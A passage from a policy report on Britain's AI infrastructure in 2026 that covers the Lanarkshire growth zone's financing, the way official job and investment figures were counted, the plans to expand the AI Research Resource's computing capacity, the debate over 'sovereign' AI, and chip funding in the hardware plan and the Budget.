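Lanarkshire became the fifth zone on 29 January 2026. Its developer, the British company DataVita, is working with CoreWeave, an American firm that pledged £1.5 billion for British data centres in September 2025. UK Parliament's *Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone Designation and Delivery Update* (2026), a ministerial statement, promises £8.2 billion of private investment, more than 3,400 jobs and up to 500MW of computing powered by renewable energy on the site. A further £540 million over 15 years would pay for training, children's coding clubs and local charities.

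By August DataVita had raised some of the money. The Cabinet Office's *Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone secures £300 million investment* (2026) names five lenders, including ING, Santander and the Scottish National Investment Bank. Their money will be used to extend DataVita's existing data centre, DV1, and build a second. The £300 million is less than 4% of the £8.2 billion, but both the lenders and the buildings it will fund have been identified. DataVita's managing director, Danny Quinn, said that work was well advanced and "every megawatt is contracted", meaning that customers had already signed up for the capacity.

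The state's National Wealth Fund guaranteed £202 million of the £300 million, so taxpayers might have to cover much of the loss if DataVita cannot repay. The fund's chief executive, Oliver Holbourn, said private finance could be hard to secure for new infrastructure on this scale. If that is right, public support made more difference here than at Blyth, where Blackstone had the money and the land before the zone existed.

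In the same press release, Dell said it would move its Scottish team to an office in Lanarkshire's AI Innovation Park. That may bring skilled jobs to the area, but it adds no computing capacity.

### Power and customers

DataVita is unusual in having signed customers. *Healey’s grid pledge faces test as data centre pipeline stalls* (Koopman, 2026) reported research by Science Works that found only 13% of Britain's planned data-centre capacity was under construction in October 2026. More than two-fifths had no announced tenant. Will Stone, who contributed to the research, said planning and the grid were known problems but that "demand for UK compute might be low too".

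Weak demand would be a more serious problem for the zones than slow connections, because ministers can move a project up the queue but cannot make anyone rent space in it. The finding is not conclusive, since some tenants may have signed privately and others may be waiting for a firm date for power, as Microsoft was at Loughton before it withdrew. High electricity prices also reduce demand, because a company that doesn't need its computing to be in Britain can buy it more cheaply abroad.

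### "38 of 50"

In its January 2026 progress report, DSIT announced that it had met 38 of the plan's 50 actions, and it set up a public dashboard to track all 50. DSIT does not define "met" in its introduction to the dashboard, but in the progress report it lists the designation of five zones among its achievements and "bringing AI Growth Zones from designation to delivery" among the work still to do. On that basis, designation alone could count as meeting the zone action, as the wording of Clifford's recommendation allowed.

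DSIT was less careful about the results, writing that the zones were "generating £28.2 billion in investment, creating more than 15,000 jobs". In its statement to UK Parliament on the same day, the government said only that it expected the zones to support "up to 15,000 jobs" and at least £28 billion in investment. *What are data centres and how sustainable are they?*, from Parliament's science advisers at POST, accurately calls the money "planned investment".

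The £28.2 billion total for all five zones appears to exclude the speculative £20 billion, because the North East's full £30 billion would exceed that total. Subtracting Blackstone's £10 billion in the North East and Lanarkshire's £8.2 billion leaves about £10 billion for the other three zones.

The figure of 15,000 jobs is less well supported. EuropeanPowell reports that DSIT took the developer's estimate for the North East, reused it for South Wales, and scaled it down to get 3,400 for Lanarkshire. The government commissioned an outside estimate only for North Wales, from the consultancy Oxford Economics. The 3,450 jobs there are less than a quarter of the national total.

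### Critics and the government's replies

The trade association techUK welcomed the progress report but warned in *Delivery must now be the focus* (2026) that completing actions "on paper" would matter less and less. It noted that many of the actions closest to practical results, such as using AI in everyday public services, were unfinished. The government largely agreed, and had already described 2026 as the year for moving the zones to delivery and given the job to the new Delivery Unit.

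MPs on the Environmental Audit Committee have been examining the environmental effects of data centres. In June 2026, industry executives and campaigners gave evidence to the committee's inquiry, *Risks and opportunities to the sustainability of data centres in the UK* (2026), and the committee was still hearing witnesses in July.

Spotlight on Corruption mainly complained about who had influenced the policy. Businesses and their trade associations accounted for 84% of ministers' meetings with outside groups about data centres between July 2024 and June 2026. Ministers met no environmental organisations and two community groups, both after deciding to designate the groups' areas. One of them, from Chapelhall in Lanarkshire, met the Science Secretary, Liz Kendall, on the day she announced the zone, according to EuropeanPowell. The group wants a pause on new zones and AI data centres until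 the government sets strict criteria.

It also counted 38 former ministers and senior officials who had gone to work for AI companies. One was DSIT's director of AI opportunities, Imran Shafi, who joined Nscale in June 2025. EuropeanPowell adds that Anthropic hired Clifford in August 2026 to lobby governments. These two appointments make the complaint about access harder to dismiss, particularly as official records of ministers' meetings do not cover Clifford's, but neither shows that anyone chose a zone improperly.

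The Green Party's deputy leader, Rachel Millward, used the findings to call on ministers to "slam the brakes on new data centres". Barber (2026) sought a response from the Cabinet Office, which has taken over AI policy from the defunct DSIT, but reported none in *Green Party accuses Labour of being ‘charmed by corporate lobbyists’*.

HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026) comes closest to an official answer. The Chancellor, John Healey, launched it the day after Spotlight on Corruption published its report. The covenant is voluntary, but developers must meet its tests to get the faster grid connections reserved for "strategic" data centres. They must cover the energy costs they create, use power and water efficiently, publish their consumption every year and agree a plan for spending on the local area. In exceptional cases they can generate their own electricity, for example with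 gas turbines, while they wait for a connection.

These conditions address several of the environmental complaints, but not the one about consultation. Residents would have no say in whether their area becomes a zone, only in how a developer spends money locally. In Northumberland, Corner objects to the whole approach, arguing that outsiders keep selling the county big schemes when it needs industries that grow from within. The county council's leader, Glen Sanderson, welcomed the Blyth campus in 2024 because he expected it to bring thousands of direct and indirect jobs.

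## Public computing power and sovereign AI: what Britain itself controls

Private developers decide how much gets built in the growth zones. The government has far more control over the AI Research Resource (AIRR), because it pays for the machines and sets the rules on who uses them. It aims to expand the AIRR from 21 AI exaFLOPS in 2025 to 420 by 2030. The latest official total, which DSIT published in January 2026, is still 21.

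### Progress towards 420 exaFLOPS

Nearly all of that capacity is at Isambard-AI, which the University of Bristol built with Nvidia and the American computer maker HPE in just under two years, according to the university's *UK's most powerful supercomputer launches in Bristol*. London Economics, a consultancy that evaluated the AIRR for BIST, called the speed and efficiency of the set-up "remarkable", Salmon reports. Universities ran 414 projects on the AIRR, and about two-fifths of all users said access had led to new products, services or other innovations. That is encouraging, but these users were describing their own results and had paid nothing for the computing. Other countries have kept building supercomputers, and in the year to November 2026 Isambard-AI slipped from 11th to 15th in the standard ranking and Dawn from 92nd to 117th.

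The only new machine since the baseline is Zenith, an upgrade to Dawn at Cambridge. DSIT and UKRI paid £36 million for it, and the government promised in *Cambridge supercomputer set to get 6 times more powerful* to increase capacity there sixfold by spring 2026. Dell supplied the machine, which uses AMD chips, according to National Technology News' *University of Cambridge launches new supercomputer initiative with AMD and Dell*. Cambridge formally launched it in June.

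The AIRR now has at most about 33 exaFLOPS, or 8% of the target, even if Dawn stays on alongside Zenith. This upper limit adds an estimate for Zenith to the official total, which predates it. DSIT counted only 2 exaFLOPS in 2024, when Dawn was already running, so Zenith, at six times Dawn's computing power, has at most 12. That is too small for Zenith to be the machine that DSIT promised in January 2025, which was to at least double the resource.

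DSIT also plans to rent capacity. A notice on Find a Tender, the government's procurement website, values a cloud contract at £250 million including VAT. It would cover a reserved core of computing, with the option of more. DSIT's *AIRR Expansion AI Cloud Compute* (2025) says the department wants one main contractor to manage several cloud providers. DSIT was still consulting suppliers in February 2026, and in July it still described the service as a future addition.

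Most of the missing capacity will have to come from a £750 million supercomputer that Keir Starmer announced in June 2026. DSIT's *Expression of Interest* (2026) sets out two phases. The first, drawing up to 10MW, should start in early 2028, and the full system, drawing 20MW to 30MW, in the financial year 2029–30. That leaves very little room for delay before the deadline. DSIT was still looking for a host in August, and its notice gives the machine's budget and power draw but not its performance in exaFLOPS.

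More than half of the budget, £400 million, is for specialised chips, mainly for inference (running already-trained models). The other £350 million has to cover conventional chips and the data centre. Clifford wanted the AIRR to train several models a year, but inference chips are not designed for training. If the AIRR relies on them to reach 420 exaFLOPS, some of that capacity may be poorly suited to training.

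Zenith, the cloud contract and the new machine total £1.04 billion, roughly the full amount that the UK Compute Roadmap set aside for the AIRR. Zenith cost at least £3 million per exaFLOPS and the Roadmap's budget allows about £2.5 million, so DSIT still needs prices to fall slightly. All of this is British public money. The deal contributed none of it, because the memorandum commits no funds and the companies made their pledges for their own businesses. Some AIRR spending has gone to American companies, since Nvidia, HPE, Dell and AMD are among its suppliers.

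Demand for public computing power is growing faster than supply. London Economics found that there was enough capacity in the period it studied but warned that it was starting to run short, partly because start-ups were now getting a share. Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reports over 200 applications in three months, for more than 67 million GPU hours. If all 5,448 of Isambard-AI's chips ran continuously for a year, they would provide about 48 million GPU hours. Until new machines arrive, doubling the start-ups' allocation leaves less for everyone else.

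A second consultancy, Technopolis, told BIST that British demand for AI compute would grow from 33–40 billion GPU hours a year to 1.1 trillion by 2031. On those figures, even 420 exaFLOPS would meet less than a thousandth of demand in 2031. Technopolis also estimated that national facilities meet about 15% of today's demand for advanced compute. That share is hard to reconcile with its estimate of current demand, because Isambard-AI's 48 million GPU hours are little more than a thousandth of the total. The 15% comes from a survey that Technopolis thought over-represented users of national facilities, so the true share is probably much lower.

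### How many chips the target needs

Isambard-AI's chip count gives a rough idea of what 420 exaFLOPS means in hardware. A petaFLOPS is a thousandth of an exaFLOPS.

- 21 exaFLOPS ÷ 5,448 chips = about 3.85 petaFLOPS per chip
- 420 − 21 = 399 exaFLOPS still to find
- 399 exaFLOPS ÷ 3.85 petaFLOPS = about 103,500 chips, or nineteen more Isambard-AIs

The first line assigns all 21 exaFLOPS to Isambard-AI, a small error because DSIT's total also covers Dawn. Nvidia rates the chip at 3.96 petaFLOPS at 8-bit precision, assuming it can skip many of the zeros in a calculation. Its rating closely matches the figure here, which suggests that the government counts the same way. Real programs run well below this peak speed.

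Newer chips shrink the task considerably. On the same basis, Nvidia rates a rack of 72 GB300 GPUs, the type planned for Loughton, at 720 petaFLOPS, or 10 per chip. About 40,000 of them would fill the gap. The two best-known projects announced in September 2025 would have had more than that:

- Loughton: 23,040 GPUs × 10 petaFLOPS = about 230 exaFLOPS
- Stargate UK at full size: 31,000 GPUs × 10 petaFLOPS = 310 exaFLOPS, if it used the same chips

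Together, the two projects would provide 540 exaFLOPS, well above the government's target for 2030. If their chips were only as fast as Isambard-AI's, the total would be 208 exaFLOPS, still about ten times the AIRR's official capacity of 21. Neither project is running, and finishing both would not have increased the AIRR's capacity, because Microsoft, OpenAI and their customers would have decided how the chips were used.

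The government could have changed that by reserving a share. A tenth of Loughton's GPUs would have provided 23 exaFLOPS, more than the AIRR's official total, and would have counted as sovereign under Clifford's definition. The September announcements included no such reservation.

### The argument over "sovereign"

Ministers and companies called these private projects "sovereign" anyway. In the Roadmap, DSIT argued that large data centres in Britain would reduce reliance on overseas providers and protect parts of the economy from global shocks. OpenAI offered Stargate UK to customers who needed their data to stay under British jurisdiction. Supporters also say Britain benefits from hosting the best chips and from work for British firms such as Nscale and the chip designer Arm.

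Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, made the case more carefully in June 2026. According to *UK Sovereign AI* (Hazell, 2026), he argued that sovereignty means having enough leverage for Britain to make its own choices, not owning every layer of the technology. Matt Harris, who runs HPE in Britain and Ireland, agreed, saying Britain could not outspend the largest cloud companies but could be cleverer than them.

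Andy Hazell, who works on Isambard-AI at Bristol, is more worried about dependence. He describes how Anthropic shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then the most capable models it offered, worldwide that month, days after their release. An American export order had barred foreign nationals from using them, and Anthropic withdrew the models instead of trying to separate its users. "If you rent your AI from abroad, someone else holds the off switch," Hazell wrote. Alistair Pullen, chief executive of the British AI company Cosine, likewise warns businesses against depending entirely on foreign providers. Both men have an interest in the argument, since Hazell works for a public supercomputer and Pullen is building a British alternative to Fable, but the shutdown did happen. If they are right, the projects announced with the deal would have deepened Britain's dependence by tying more users to American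 companies.

Four questions help to test the two positions.

| Capacity | Who owns the machines? | Who allocates their use? | Whose law reaches them? | Who can stop the project? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI | University of Bristol, using public money | Public bodies, under AIRR policy | British law; American export rules affect new chips and parts | The British government |
| AIRR cloud (planned) | Cloud companies | DSIT | British law, plus American law if the supplier is American | DSIT or the supplier, within the contract |
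| Loughton | Nscale | Microsoft, until it withdrew | British law, plus American law through Microsoft | Nscale or its main customer |
| Stargate UK | Nscale | OpenAI and its customers | British law, plus American law through OpenAI | OpenAI |

The critics' case on ownership is weaker than it sounds, because Nscale is British and would have owned the machines at both sites. But ownership gave Britain little control, since Nscale depended on one American customer at each site and both customers stopped. BT and Nscale now plan data centres at three existing BT sites, where British companies would own both the buildings and the computers. That would be a stronger claim to sovereignty, but it would add nothing to the AIRR unless a public body reserved some of the capacity.

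Jurisdiction is also only a partial benefit. British courts and regulators have authority over a data centre in Essex, which is valuable to a bank or a hospital. But under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American courts can order American companies to hand over data they control wherever it is stored. The export order that Hazell describes applied to the users of a model, so it would have had the same effect if Anthropic had been running Fable 5 in North Tyneside.

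The claim about business for British firms is half right. Nscale has won large contracts from Microsoft, but the continuing ones are mostly for sites abroad. Arm licenses designs that Nvidia uses in its chips, so it earns money wherever those chips are installed, and a site in Britain gives it no particular advantage.

The supporters' strongest argument is access to the best chips, which the public sector has also chosen. Isambard-AI uses Nvidia chips, and Washington could make it hard to replace them. That would harm Britain more slowly than losing a model overnight, because the installed machine would keep working. Researchers can also run open-weight models on it, which anyone can download and no foreign company can switch off. Public machines therefore protect Britain against the sudden withdrawal of a model, but not against losing access to newer chips.

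### What the Sovereign AI Unit has funded

The first projects of the Sovereign AI Unit, now called Sovereign AI, were small. They included £8 million for OpenBind, a consortium building an open dataset on how potential drugs bind to proteins, and a fellowship that places AI specialists in British laboratories. Its £500 million venture fund followed in April 2026.

The fund has backed several chip companies. It invested in OLIX in a funding round of at least £100 million announced in August, and in November it invested in Fractile, a Bristol and London firm, with the British Business Bank (Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026)). It has also supported Potential Sciences, which uses AI to design medicines, with money and computing time (Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI puts cash and compute behind UK startup* (2026)). Sovereign AI's offer to founders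 includes up to 1 million GPU hours on the AIRR for each start-up, equivalent to running about 114 chips for a year. That is enough to develop a specialised model but far too little to train a rival to the largest ones.

Sovereign AI also runs a £180 million scheme that makes the government an early customer of British AI companies. It awarded the first two contracts on 2 December 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026). Arondite won £3.1 million for software that lets the armed forces swap one supplier's AI model for another without replacing the underlying systems. Doubleword won £2 million to give government departments access to open-weight models on machines in Britain. The contracts use less than 3% of the scheme's budget, but they directly address the off-switch problem, because a department that can change models depends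 much less on any one supplier.

Clifford wanted national champions at the frontier, not just useful start-ups, and Sovereign AI has not yet produced one. The most relevant attempt is by Cosine, one of the companies it chose to support. Cosine is training a coding model called Lumen Sovereign, with advice from BT, Lloyds, BAE Systems and others, and planned to deliver it in late 2026.

### The hardware plan and the Budget

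In June 2026 the government set out its plans for chips in DSIT's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026). In the foreword, Liz Kendall, then Science Secretary, said Britain could either remain dependent on technology "developed and controlled elsewhere" or build its own capability. The tone had changed markedly since September 2025, when ministers cited 120,000 Nvidia GPUs as evidence that Britain was becoming an AI maker. Policy changed less, as DSIT said it would keep buying from established global suppliers and would not try to reproduce the whole supply chain in Britain.

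DSIT valued the plan at over £1.1 billion of "public and private investment". The main public items alone reach that figure:

| Measure | Amount |
|---|---|
| The new AIRR supercomputer, including £400m for specialised chips | £750m |
| British Business Bank money for a chip investment fund | Up to £150m |
| Hardware research, prototypes and testing | £120m |
| Skills | £80m |
| Research on hardware security | £18m |

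The AIRR supercomputer makes up about two-thirds of the total, so adding the hardware plan to the Roadmap's spending would probably count the same machine twice. The investment fund shows how hard it is to keep American firms out of a sovereignty policy, since it will be run by Playground Global, an American firm that is opening its first office abroad in Britain to do so.

The plan's most distinctive measure is an advance market commitment, in which the government agrees to buy a product before it is on the market. DSIT had intended to award the contracts in the summer, but ministers announced them on 6 December, with £146.8 million for Fractile, OLIX and Lumai, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million in further support* (2026). All three companies will supply the AIRR. The government is now both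 an investor in and a customer of Fractile and OLIX, which should help them raise private money. It also concentrates the risk, because if their chips disappoint, taxpayers could lose on the shares and the AIRR would be short of computing power.

Two days later, the Cabinet Office's *Over £300 million of investment delivered in six months to reindustrialise Britain* (2026) included these contracts in the total "delivered" since June. The money may be committed, but the first phase of the supercomputer that will use the chips is not due until 2028. The announcement also included £9.8 million for a smaller machine at Durham University, where British chip companies will be able to show their hardware to customers.

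The October Budget contained more than £700 million for AI safety and British technology firms (Koopman, *Budget 2026*, 2026). Most of it, £415 million, went to biosecurity, cyber defence and the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The Sovereign AI fund got an extra £60 million, and Edinburgh will host an £18 million academy for chip design (University of Edinburgh, *Edinburgh to host £18m UK Advanced Chip Design Academy*).

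"We cannot afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas," Narayan said, and the Treasury promised that the package would cut dependence on other countries. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic are to give the new biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models, more than three times the extra money for Sovereign AI. The credits may well be good value for a laboratory that needs the most capable models, but they leave it exposed to the kind of shutdown Hazell describes.

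In September 2026, executives from BT, Leonardo, Kainos and other companies signed an open letter asking for over £20 billion across five years for computing, data centres, energy and procurement, according to *'Resilience or reliance'* (Koopman, 2026). They warned that countries without these things risk depending on decisions made elsewhere. At £4 billion a year, the programme would cost about twenty times the spending planned for the AIRR in the Roadmap.

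Many of the signatories could expect to win some of that work. Cosine, which coordinated the letter, already has Sovereign AI's support. HPE, another signatory, is an American company that helped to build Isambard-AI. The signatories' diagnosis is close to the government's, but the Budget a month later offered nothing on that scale. They had also asked for a Sovereign AI Capability Plan within 90 days, by 27 December 2026.
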